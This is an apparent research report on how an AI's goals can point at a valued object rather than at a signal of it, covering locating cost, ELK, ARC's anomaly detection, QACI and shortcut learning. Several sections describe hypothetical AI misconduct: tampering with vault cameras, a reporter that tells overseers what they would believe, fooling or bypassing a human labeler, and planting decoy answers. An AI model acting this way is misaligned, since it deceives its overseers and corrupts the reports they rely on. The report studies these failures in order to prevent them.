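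Another reader mentioned the Mandelbrot set, a shape defined by a very short equation but with endlessly detailed edges. Human values might be like this, easy to specify but extremely exacting. People who improved their own minds might also develop ever more detailed preferences. Q Home answered that the principle only has to hold for the values people have today. That may be enough for an AI with a limited task, but an agent that acts for people over a long period would also need to handle their later values.

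### Hard cases

The general arguments allow exceptions, and some of the things people care about most seem to be among them. The literature on these cases doesn't compare them with locating cost or natural latents, so the comparisons here are this report's own inferences.

**A loved person and a perfect replica.** The philosopher Christopher Grau argues that love is partly historical, and that explaining this requires treating the beloved as irreplaceable. His paper *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* discusses a $2.3 million project to clone a dog called Missy. Her owners accepted that the clone would not be Missy, but hoped to go on loving in the new dog what they had loved in her.

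Young children already make this distinction. In Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, a conjuring trick made it look as though a machine could copy objects. The children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as a toy they slept with, than for a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter refused to have their attachment object copied, and most of the others wanted the original back.

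But the children may not have believed the copies were perfect. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster that a machine had apparently duplicated. These children thought the new hamster had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. Children might therefore reject a copied toy because they think something invisible is missing, rather than because they value the original's history.

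A perfect replica of a person is mainly a problem for natural latents. The replica has the same body and memories as the original, so any latent that depends only on present features has the same value for both. Doubrovinski's method of changing a pattern and looking for the effects later doesn't single out the original either, since a change made before the copying would show up in both.

Locating cost can distinguish "her" from "anyone exactly like her", but which of the two has the lower cost depends on the locator. A program that finds the woman before the copying and then follows her body stays with the original. A program that searches for anyone matching her description finds both the original and the copy, and needs an extra bit to pick out the original. With 1,000 replicas, it would need about ten extra bits, so "anyone exactly like her" would get about 1,000 times the weight of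 "her".

Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, counts something as irreplaceable if it is valuable because of properties that nothing else could come to have. On this account, if the *Mona Lisa* burned, new and even better paintings could make up the amount of value lost, but they wouldn't fully replace it.

George Newman and Paul Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) examines why people value originals more than identical duplicates. In five experiments, participants read about an original object and its duplicate. The type of object varied, for example a painting or a piece of furniture, as did the circumstances in which each version was made. The results supported two explanations: people value the original as a unique creative act, and they value its physical contact with the artist. Some philosophers disagree with this preference because they regard a work of art as something abstract,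 which a perfect copy contains just as fully.

For anyone who values the original, the *Mona Lisa* is a difficult case for the idea that valuable things have many records. If there are 100 million reproductions, the image has 100 million records, and the wooden panel is only one of them. Each doubling of the records saves one bit, so the image takes about 27 fewer bits to locate than the panel. Burning the panel would destroy very little information about the picture, yet most people would consider it a terrible loss. A program that can read the whole of history can locate the panel in fewer bits, because it can trace the copies back to it.

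**Suffering that leaves no outside trace.** *The pointers problem distilled* notes that human values depend on information nobody can collect, such as another person's inner experience or the condition of beings we don't know exist. Suppose someone alone in a room is in terrible pain for a minute, then recovers and forgets it, and nothing outside their brain records it. The pain has no mutual information with the surroundings and leaves no records there, so both tests would miss it. A natural latent might still exist within the brain if the pain affects many regions in the same way, but someone would have to choose those regions as the parts.

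Locating cost also handles this case better, because a program that can read every part of the world doesn't need outside records. Locating a region the size of a brain takes about 277 bits, and picking out one minute in the history of the universe takes another 53. The program also needs a decoder for pain, and nobody knows how long that decoder would be. The case doesn't refute Q Home's principle, because people understand what pain is from their own experience even when they can't observe a particular instance.

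**Consent.** The same physical act can be acceptable or terrible depending on whether someone agreed to it, knew what they were agreeing to and was free to refuse. All three conditions have to hold, so no single one establishes consent. If the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, consent is present one time in eight, and there are 0.54 bits of uncertainty about it. Checking one condition leaves an average of 0.41 bits, about three quarters of the original uncertainty. A natural latent would have to be redundant over these conditions, and consent is far from redundant.

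Locating consent is also hard. Whether someone was free to refuse depends on what would have happened if they had, which isn't in the actual history of the world. The decoder has to run the simulation again with a refusal in it and decide whether the consequences amount to coercion. Threatening to hit someone clearly does, looking disappointed usually doesn't, and there are many cases in between. These cases also count against Wentworth's claim of discreteness, since people can have slightly different concepts of consent and argue about the differences.

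Many people would go to more trouble to save a species with 20 surviving members than to save 20 domestic cats. Ranking concepts by how many things record them gives the opposite order. The world has 500 million cats, so 25 million times as many bodies record the shared features of cats as record those of the rare species, which puts cats about 25 bits ahead. The species also has a poor natural latent, because 20 animals can't be divided into large groups that each give a good estimate of what the species is like.

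For individual animals, locating cost reverses this. Once a program has a test for each species, it needs about 4 more bits to pick out one of the 20 rare animals and about 29 to pick out one cat. If the two tests were equally long, the prior would favour the rare individual over any particular cat. This matches what conservationists want, but for a bad reason, since the same calculation would favour a misshapen brick over an ordinary one if few bricks had that shape.

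People can care about distant strangers they will never hear of, such as the victims of the unreported massacre in *The Pointers Problem*. These victims are easy to understand, and each is as good an example of a person as anyone else, but they are a problem for locators that start from a landmark. If a program lists everyone by distance from the agent's owner, specifying the owner's neighbour takes hardly any bits, while specifying a stranger four billion places down the list takes about 32. The prior then gives the neighbour about four billion times as much weight as the stranger. Some people care more about their neighbours, but few would accept that ratio.

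### What a value is about and how much each instance counts

A pointer determines what a value is about, such as people's suffering, but not how much each person's suffering counts. The agent uses the prior to choose between pointers, for instance between "people's suffering" and "people's complaints". After that, it doesn't need to use the number of bits again to rank the people.

Equal weights are easy to specify. A program can add up the suffering of everything that passes its test for being a person, without specifying where each one is. Including a stranger on another continent, or a being nobody has discovered, then takes no extra bits. The extreme ratios appear only if the agent locates each individual separately and uses the prior to measure how much that individual matters.

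To show how strange this would be, Carlsmith imagines that God creates a million identical men called Joe and puts them in identical white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. A program can extract any Joe's experiences by giving his room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010). He also imagines generating programs with a three-sided coin, so each extra digit divides the weight by three. The occupant of room 1 therefore gets 3³, or 27, times the weight of the occupant of room 10. With a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, the ratio would be 8.

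Room 1,000,000 takes 20 digits, so its occupant gets less than a billionth of the weight of the man in room 1, who has about a third of the total for all million rooms. If these weights measured how much we should care about each man, they would justify letting the man in the last room lose an arm to give the man in the first room a sweet. Yet the men are equally real and would suffer equally. Swapping their door numbers would also swap whose arm mattered more, although nothing about the men had changed.

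Carlsmith concedes that the room-number example is oversimplified, since the shortest real locator would probably use something else. But any locator has to distinguish a million identical men, and most of them will need long codes. Carlsmith thinks weighting people by the length of their codes is a kind of prejudice, like caring more about people with green hats. The main defence of this weighting is that equal weights for infinitely many people can't add up to a finite total, so some unequal weighting may be unavoidable in an infinite world.

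The extra weight for minds on thicker computers raises a similar problem. In Christiano's version of the theory, a simulation on a computer two atoms thick gets twice the weight of one on a computer one atom thick. Dai asked about someone living in the thicker computer who could either move to the thinner one or let a coin toss decide whether to shut the simulation down. Both options halve the expected weight, so the theory makes them equally bad. But the person wouldn't feel the move, while the coin toss carries a 50% chance of death.

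Dai suggested that the measure of how much we care about someone could be related to locating cost without being equal to it. He argued that if human values are complex, this measure need not be as simple as possible. A parent may care far more about their own child than about a stranger's, slightly more about a cousin's child than about a stranger's, and equally about two strangers at different distances. An agent acting for that parent would need a rule that includes these differences, even if that rule took many bits to write down.

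## How a short pointer can pick a signal instead of its cause

"People's suffering" and "people's complaints" fit many of the same examples because suffering usually causes the complaints. Similarly, the strawberry on the blue plate reflects red light, the light reaches a camera, the camera writes a file, and the owner looks at the picture and says the strawberry is still there. While everything works normally, a pointer to any step in this chain gives the right answer. Which step it picks matters once the agent can act, because the agent can preserve the file without preserving the strawberry.

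Locating cost is often lower for later links in a causal chain. A program needs a long decoder to recognise a strawberry among molecules, but people build sensors and computers to make information easy to read. A memory cell's charge might show whether the strawberry is there, and a program can read that charge with a very short decoder.

### A sensor that takes fewer bits than the fruit

The toy world with a row of 2²⁰ cells shows the size of the effect. Suppose a fruit is an arbitrary pattern of 200 cells that may be present at a certain place in the row, and a camera sets one other cell to 1 whenever the pattern is there. These figures, like the earlier ones for this world, come from counting alternatives.

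A pointer to the camera's cell takes 20 bits, which give the cell's number. A pointer to the fruit takes 220 bits, 20 for the place and 200 for the pattern. The locating-cost prior therefore gives the camera's cell 2²⁰⁰ times as much weight as the fruit.

Showing the agent more fruit doesn't reduce this gap, because both pointers fit those examples. The owner needs examples where the two disagree, such as a cap over the lens or a picture of a fruit held in front of it, and has to label them by looking at the plate. If the labels are always right, one such example rules out the camera's cell. If the owner mislabels a fraction ε of examples, a label that conflicts with the camera's cell could be a mistake, so each distinguishing example gives only log₂((1 − ε)/ε) bits of evidence.

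| Share of labels that are wrong | Bits per distinguishing example | Examples needed to overcome 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 64 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 21 |
| None | No limit | 1 |

The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the gap. If recognising the fruit took 10,000 bits instead of 200, the owner would need about 1,500 distinguishing examples at an error rate of 1%. The examples would also have to be varied, because if all 1,500 involved a capped lens, the agent could still use the camera's cell with an exception for caps, which might add only a few dozen bits.

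### When the label is the last link

Examples can rule out the camera because the owner can check the plate without it. But the owner's judgement also reaches the agent as a signal. In Arbital's version, one person puts objects in front of a webcam and another presses a button for each strawberry. No example can favour "strawberry" over "whatever makes the button go down", because the button press is the label.

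Labeling mistakes make the agent more likely to pick the signal instead of its cause. In an Arbital example, the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A pointer to button presses fits this label, but a pointer to strawberries doesn't. If the agent assumes that 1% of labels are wrong, the strawberry pointer needs about 6.6 extra bits to account for each such slip.

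The agent can't settle the matter by experiment either. If it makes a plastic strawberry that fools the second person, that person presses the button. If the agent presses the button itself, it also gets a positive label. Each result supports the hypothesis that the label tracks a later link in the causal chain than the strawberry. The problem may not appear at first. An agent that knows little psychology could learn "strawberry" correctly, then switch to a model of the person once it understands people better.

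A designer could forbid concepts that refer to the person or the button. Arbital warns that the agent might then use very complicated properties of the object on the pedestal that together amount to a model of what would fool the person. Limiting the concept's complexity could help, but only if the concept of a real strawberry fits within the limit. The designer could also build a conservative agent that stays close to the approved examples, perhaps by buying the same brand of strawberries from the same supermarket. This avoids many strange plans but makes the agent less useful.

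Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes a small test for any solution. The algorithm being tested must be able to learn goals about either its sense data or the causes of that data, and it must be able to fool its own senses. It passes if it pursues the cause instead of fooling its senses.

### More copies of the same picture

Redundancy can favour a signal over the strawberry that caused it, because photographs and reports leave traces in many places, just as the strawberry does. Suppose there is a strawberry on the plate half the time, the camera's file is wrong 1% of the time, and a thousand people have copies of the file. Each copy shares 1 bit of mutual information with the file but only 0.92 bits with the presence of the strawberry, so the totals are 1,000 bits for the file and about 920 for the strawberry.

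As with the million qubits that were all wrong together, the exact natural latent over the copies is the file, not the strawberry. The extra copies can lower the locating cost of the file's contents by up to 10 bits.

Separate sensors are better than copies of one sensor. If two cameras make independent mistakes, their readings share no information once the strawberry's presence is known, so its presence satisfies mediation exactly and nearly satisfies redundancy. This advantage can disappear when the agent acts, because a plan that tampers with both cameras makes their mistakes agree.

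### A reporter that predicts beliefs

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a chain that ends in a person's belief. An AI controls a vault containing a diamond. A program called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each plan, and people approve plans with good forecasts. Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras. More cameras would help, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't want people to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

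The predictor must take tampering into account to forecast the pictures correctly. The authors therefore want to train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor's state implies about the diamond and reports it.
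- A human simulator works out what the cameras will show and reports what a person watching them would believe.

If the AI tampers with the cameras in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people's labels contain mistakes that the human simulator can reproduce, the human simulator will fit the training data better than the direct translator.

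A preference for shorter programs may stop favouring the direct translator as the predictor becomes more complicated. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, but that model stays the same length however complicated the predictor becomes. The direct translator may have to get longer, because it has to connect human concepts to an increasingly unfamiliar description of the world.

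Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life. In their example, people see only how many cells are live in each 1,000-by-1,000 region. They explain the changing totals with a short list of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. A direct translator must contain the cell pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. The rules for how the objects behave grow more slowly. A five-cell glider has a short pattern, but for large enough objects the human simulator could be the shorter program.

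*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* objects that "predict what humans think" is a short phrase for a complex program, which has to learn to reason like a person. But the post accepts that the direct translator may be much more complex. The objection is also weaker for locating cost, because a complete physics simulation already contains the people. The pointer would only have to find one of them and read what they say or write, without including its own model of human reasoning.

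### Attempts to penalise the human simulator

Better labels are harder for a human simulator to match. The person who planned the tampering could label the example, or AI assistants could help people understand what happened. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter could then simulate the better-informed person instead. It would still give wrong answers about tampering that this person couldn't understand.

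Another approach is to penalize the reporter for using information that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to compute where the diamond is before it can compute the final picture, so this should favour the earlier link. But what people will believe can sometimes be determined before the diamond's location is. Suppose a robber tampers with the cameras so that they will always show the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the cameras have been tampered with, the reporter can predict that people will think the diamond is safe, before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes it.

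Correlations between answers might also expose a human simulator. In one example, an innocent-looking action has a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of actually stopping the robber. People don't understand the action and give each outcome a 1% chance. The cameras show a safe diamond about half the time, so the human simulator splits that probability evenly and reports a 25% chance of each outcome. It reports only a 0.5% chance of both, although independent events with those probabilities would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without this negative correlation.

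People could penalise reporters for suspicious correlations, but a reporter could learn to adjust its answers to avoid them. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that adjusting answers would always be easier than answering honestly, and they regard the penalty approach as unfinished. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding answers that vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could defeat this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the pictures.

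If a rule favoured the direct translator, a few bad labels might not matter. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Locating cost alone doesn't provide such a rule, since it may favour the human simulator even when every label is right.

### The explanation for the gliders

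In ARC's Game of Life example, scientists try to identify the object by its role in causing the observations. Their model starts from a random grid with 10% of the cells alive and reproduces the surprising link between sensors A and B. They want to find the reason for this link in the model's calculations without already knowing what a glider looks like.

ARC begins with a rough estimate that treats every cell as independent. Under this estimate, the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. The estimate is inaccurate because neighbouring cells soon become correlated and some groups of live cells last indefinitely. It also implies that A and B fire independently, so it doesn't explain the pattern.

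A better explanation traces how a glider produces the pattern. The random starting grid contains the five live cells of a glider at about 0.004% of positions. A glider will often meet only empty cells, and if it is on the correct diagonal, it sets off A and then B 100 steps later. This explanation predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of timesteps, which is less than half the observed rate of 0.01% but 40 times the rate expected from chance.

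The explanation can then serve as a glider detector. When both sensors fire in a new case, a program checks whether a glider formed and whether its path was clear. The check is about events on the grid, so a false sensor reading wouldn't satisfy it. This goes further than recognising gliders as real patterns, because it also specifies which pattern the scientists meant.

### Several possible causes

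A more complete explanation would include other ways for both sensors to fire. ARC supposes that gliders account for 0.004% of timesteps, coincidences for 0.0001%, and acorns for 0.000001%. An acorn is a small pattern that grows into a large mess, which might happen to reach the sensors at the right times. A detector that accepted every cause in the explanation would accept all three.

Coincidences are easy to exclude because they don't contribute to the correlation between A and B. To exclude acorns, the scientists could look for any explanation that accounts for at least 99.9% of the correlation but doesn't cover the new case. If gliders alone account for 99.99%, the explanation can leave out acorns, so the detector flags an acorn as a possible false positive.

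This method also rejects some real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that repeatedly produces gliders. In the original explanation, gliders form by chance in the starting grid, so a glider from a gun looks like an anomaly. The scientists could add labelled examples of guns, but they might not have any they could trust. For example, guns might appear only in worlds with AI systems that could also tamper with the sensors.

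### The latest common cause

ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, to avoid rejecting gliders because of how they formed. The random starting grid, the gun and the glider can all cause both A and B to fire, but the glider comes last. A detector that pointed to the glider could work regardless of how the glider formed.

ARC's proposed test considers explanations that account for the correlation in the training data and for each of A and B firing in the new case. If any of these explanations fails to account for A and B firing together in that case, the detector flags the case as possibly not a glider. When one glider hits both sensors, explaining why B fired should require following that glider past A, wherever it came from, whereas the firings can be explained separately if two gliders caused them.

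| What happens | Verdict ARC expects |
|---|---|
| One glider hits A and another hits B | Not a glider |
| A glider hits A and then debris, and a new glider forms nearby and hits B | Not a glider |
| A glider starts to break up, but a second piece of debris restores it | Probably not a glider |
| A gun makes a glider that hits A and B | A glider, if the method works |
| Machinery clears a path for a glider from A to B | A glider, if the method works |

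ARC doesn't know whether the method will work. A correlation is a fact about many cases, so it isn't clear what it means to explain one in a single case. ARC thinks one of its methods for estimating probabilities can make sense of this, but doesn't know whether others can.

Another difficulty is that anyone can split an explanation using an irrelevant fact. Suppose that cell 33,004 is rarely alive in the training data. An explanation that covers only cases where it is dead still accounts for nearly all of the correlation, but doesn't cover a new case where the cell is alive. Every new case has some unusual feature like this, so the detector could flag all of them. Preferring the simplest explanation might prevent this, but ARC doesn't think simplicity always works and hopes instead to find a stricter definition of when an explanation covers a case.

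### Which observations single out a strawberry

ARC would start with the correlation between a strawberry's shape, colour, seeds and flavour. These features usually occur together because strawberries share a genetic history and keep their properties over time. A plastic imitation fails the test because it produces the observations in a different way. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should pass, although ARC notes that an unprecedented way of picking it could cause the same trouble as a glider gun.

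An atom-for-atom replica also fails, because a copying machine, rather than the usual cause, made its features occur together. ARC at first considered rejecting the replica a bug but now thinks it is right. Someone who asks an AI to take them across town doesn't want it to kill them and create a perfect copy at the destination. Rejecting copies also fits the preference for a particular person or toy over an exact duplicate, which a pointer based only on present features can't capture.

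The method still depends on the choice of observations. If the agent has only a thousand copies of one photograph, their latest common cause is the camera's file, not the strawberry. The strawberry becomes the latest common cause when the observations reach the agent by separate routes, such as light, weight and smell. If all the evidence passes through one person's reports, the latest common cause may be that person's belief. The owner therefore needs observations whose causal routes split at the valued object, not just a large number of observations.

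### ARC's later work

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the approach to the vault. Cameras normally show the same diamond from one moment to the next because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason. An anomaly detector would compare the reason in each new case with the normal reason.

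ARC suggested three small experiments. In the first, a robot moves rocks and a diamond around a grid with two cameras and a pressure plate, and after 200 steps a robber tries to push the diamond off the edge. A successful detector would flag cases where diamond-coloured rocks were in front of the cameras and something of the right weight was on the plate. The second uses a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid with sensors 50 cells apart on a diagonal. The detector has to distinguish one glider that takes 200 steps to travel between them from two gliders that happen to arrive 200 steps apart. In the third, a program turns 10,000 bits into a picture of lines, squares and circles, and the detector has to distinguish a square that the program drew from four separate lines that happen to form one.

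ARC expected ordinary training to solve these examples, because simulating a person would not be the easier option. It wanted to see whether a method based on explanations could solve them too. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked for every model and task.

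ARC has since turned to a more basic problem, how to estimate a network's behaviour from its internal calculations. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers says that nobody has stated the hope for anomaly detection as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold while ARC studies why networks perform well. Some of its researchers remain optimistic, and a working detector could still distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because the cameras were hacked.

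In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano explains why he has returned to lead ARC. He still thinks explanations could help define goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, but ARC has done little recent work on this because the main obstacle is finding explanations at all. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them for neural networks is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

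### Finding a question in a simulated universe

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", locates two pieces of data, a question stored on a computer and the answer someone later writes, so it doesn't have to locate strawberries or diamonds directly. The AI then works out what answer the person would have written if the computer had contained a different question. In Leake and Persson's version, the first question asks for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions, and the AI tries to choose an action that scores well.

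This moves the valued thing to a convenient place in the causal chain. The answer can express what the person wants without the designer having to define it in terms of physics. But the scheme still has to find the right data, and that search can fail in two ways.

A naive mislocation is an accidental error. The program might extract the right string from the world by a strange route that doesn't correspond to the computer's memory. Replacing the question would then produce nonsense, or change something the person never reads. Leake and Persson test candidate locations partly by making such replacements, and give more weight to those where the changed world shares more of its past with the original.

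In an adversarial mislocation, someone creates false targets for the search to find. The AI could fill the space around it with fake questions and answers that make its task easier, or a distant civilisation could do so to control the AI. If the real data and each fake take 300 bits to locate, a trillion fakes together have a trillion times the weight of the real data. Putting fakes beside a landmark could give them even more weight by making them easier to locate. A single fake that took only 250 bits would have 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times the weight of the real data.

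These decoys are built to exploit the locating rule, unlike the camera, which people built for another purpose. An agent that chose its pointer once, before acting, would gain nothing by creating decoys later, though it could still choose one that somebody else had already built. An agent that kept looking for whichever candidate was easiest to locate could make its goal easier to achieve by building a conspicuous substitute.

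### Looking only before the AI starts

One remedy is to locate the first instance of the AI and accept only questions and answers from before that time, because the AI can't add fakes to the period before it existed. Leake and Persson use a similar restriction. They save one large record before creating the question and another after creating it but before launching the AI. The question's location must come before that of the second record. Their scheme chooses, among the places where a pair of programs works, those closest in time to where the search begins.

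They also attach a signature to each answer, produced by a calculation that should need more computing power than the AI has. This would make false answers harder to create, but only if the AI doesn't find a shortcut. They don't yet have a formal way to check that neither the AI nor the locating programs perform the calculation.

The time restriction also depends on finding the right first instance. If the world model contains earlier copies of the AI, or simulations of it on someone else's computer, the search could select one of those. Christiano (2011) warned about a related danger long before QACI in *Hazards for formal specifications*, which discusses using short programs to specify a person. An agent with far more computing power could simulate the person and control what the specification returned. Limiting the search to the past doesn't help if the search has already selected a past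 that this agent controls.

For a strawberry, a time limit would exclude decoys that the AI builds later, but not the camera, which was there before the AI started. It would also exclude next year's strawberries, which the owner might want the AI to protect. ARC's method could in principle include those strawberries and exclude the camera, because it looks for the usual cause of the observations whenever they occur. But nobody can yet automatically find the explanations it needs in a large model, and it also needs a definition of "usual" that allows new ways of growing fruit but not new ways of faking it.

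## What trained networks show about salient and intended features

Neural networks offer some evidence about how often the easiest feature to find is also the intended one. When several features fit the labels equally well, training makes a network favour some over others, and researchers can check which one it ended up using. This resembles the weak form of the claim, in which examples narrow the candidates and the easiest remaining one is selected. However, nobody builds networks with a locating-cost prior, and a feature that is easy for a network to extract need not have a short program. Networks also learn from pictures and text that people chose to make, so they can't show what would be easy for an agent that had only a physics simulation.

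### Predictive features and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier experiments had shown that predictivity alone doesn't explain which features networks use. Many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape, so they might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. Some relied on a single pixel that indicated the label and ignored the object in the picture, much as a pointer might pick the camera's memory cell instead of the fruit.

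To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues made artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut did no better. They spread both numbers over 100 inputs and could amplify either one without changing how well it predicted the label. They trained small networks on 3,200 examples, then measured each network's shortcut bias, which is how much more it relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1.

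When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred this shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. One example network had a bias of 0.53. Adding layers increased the bias, while networks with only linear units had relatively little. The bias also grew when extra nonlinear steps in the data made the core feature harder to recover.

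Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ its average value in one of the two classes, which is larger for more predictive features. The network relies more on the shortcut when

a_shortcut × μ_shortcut > a_core × μ_core

The table applies this to a core feature that is right 90% of the time. The thresholds follow from the formula, not from an experiment.

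| How often the shortcut is right | Amplification at which the network starts to favour it |
|---|---|
| 90% | Anything above 1 |
| 85% | 1.24 times |
| 75% | 1.9 times |
| 60% | 5.1 times |

A locating-cost prior would be much less sensitive to amplification than trained networks are. In one experiment, networks were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplification. Over 3,200 examples, correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 450 more bits than correcting the core feature's. Copying a feature into 4,096 separate inputs would strengthen its signal about 64 times but shorten its address by only about 12 bits. The prior would therefore still favor the core feature unless that feature's decoder was about 440 bits longer than the shortcut's. So networks can favor a conspicuous feature when the prior would not, though the two are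 more alike when the intended feature is hard to decode.

The team found the same bias in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the pictures. The network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures that show land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy on those pictures improved when the team removed patches of the background, took away its colour or made the bird larger.

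### When the shortcut really does help

Those networks used the shortcut more than the data justified. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a different problem, which would affect even a perfect statistician. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks. During deployment, it carries none:

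- in training, I(spurious; target | core) > 0
- in deployment, I(spurious; target | core) = 0

Suppose people label strawberries by looking at a camera's file, and the labels include their mistakes. If the agent then has to protect the fruit itself, the file is spurious in this sense. A better learning algorithm can't fix this without different data or something else that favors the fruit over the file.

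Agents that learn by trial and error can have the same problem with goals, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the best-known example, from 2022. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which they had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. In another game, agents used keys to open chests and trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected every key, although half of them were useless.

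The goal "go right" needs no decoder for coins, so the locating-cost prior would probably lead to the same mistake. Collecting keys is a less clear case because recognising a key is probably about as hard as recognising a chest. The agents may have valued keys because keys were scarce in training and picking one up nearly always led to a reward.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether such agents have the wrong goal or are merely confused. It uses "distinguishing levels", in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. The trained agents played 256 of these levels for 512 steps each and were scored on both goals, although the proxy score had played no part in training. The scores suggested that agents that failed at the intended goal were still competent enough to pursue the proxy.

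The proposed remedy is to train agents on the levels where they have the most regret, meaning the largest gap between their score and the best possible score. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one level out of 10,000. An agent that always goes right loses at most 0.01% of its average reward, so ordinary training hardly corrects it. But it may lose the whole reward on that one level, so a method that selects levels with high regret will keep training the agent on it. This makes better use of rare distinguishing examples, but someone still has to score them correctly. Correct scoring is easy in a game whose program records where the coin is, but hard when the only score comes from the camera.

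### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best evidence that intended concepts are easy to find comes from comparing networks that different people trained on different data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge in practice, not only under the conditions of their theorems.

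The main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, with a vision model processing the pictures and a language model processing the captions. For each picture-caption pair, the test lists the ten other pairs that each model represents as most similar, then counts how many appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap increased as language models became more capable. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama and found an overlap of 0.135. This means the two models shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

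Other measures compare all the similarities at once instead of just the nearest neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these measures can rise with network size even if the networks share nothing. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance correlations can appear. Deeper ones provide more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs, and the best of 900 chance scores will be higher than a typical one.

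To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and used the recalculated scores as a baseline for 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a widely used global measure, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. As language models became more capable, their neighbours increasingly matched those in vision models, but the distances between items didn't match.

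### Coarse agreement

Koepke and colleagues found that even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the collection. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap between the picture and text models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models that used the same kind of data still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

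In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because there is only one other car. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. Agreement remained stable when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection, whatever its size. The models therefore have similar broad categories, but are much less similar in how they arrange the members of each category.

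One explanation for the gap is that captions leave out details such as a car's pose. Koepke and colleagues tested this by writing longer captions with an AI model. Agreement improved, but levelled off between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, agreement between vision and text models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models, although it reached 83–92% on a measure that mostly reflects the broad layout. Missing information therefore doesn't seem to account for the whole gap. This is compatible with the theory of natural latents, which describes what information two agents' concepts share but not how each agent arranges it.

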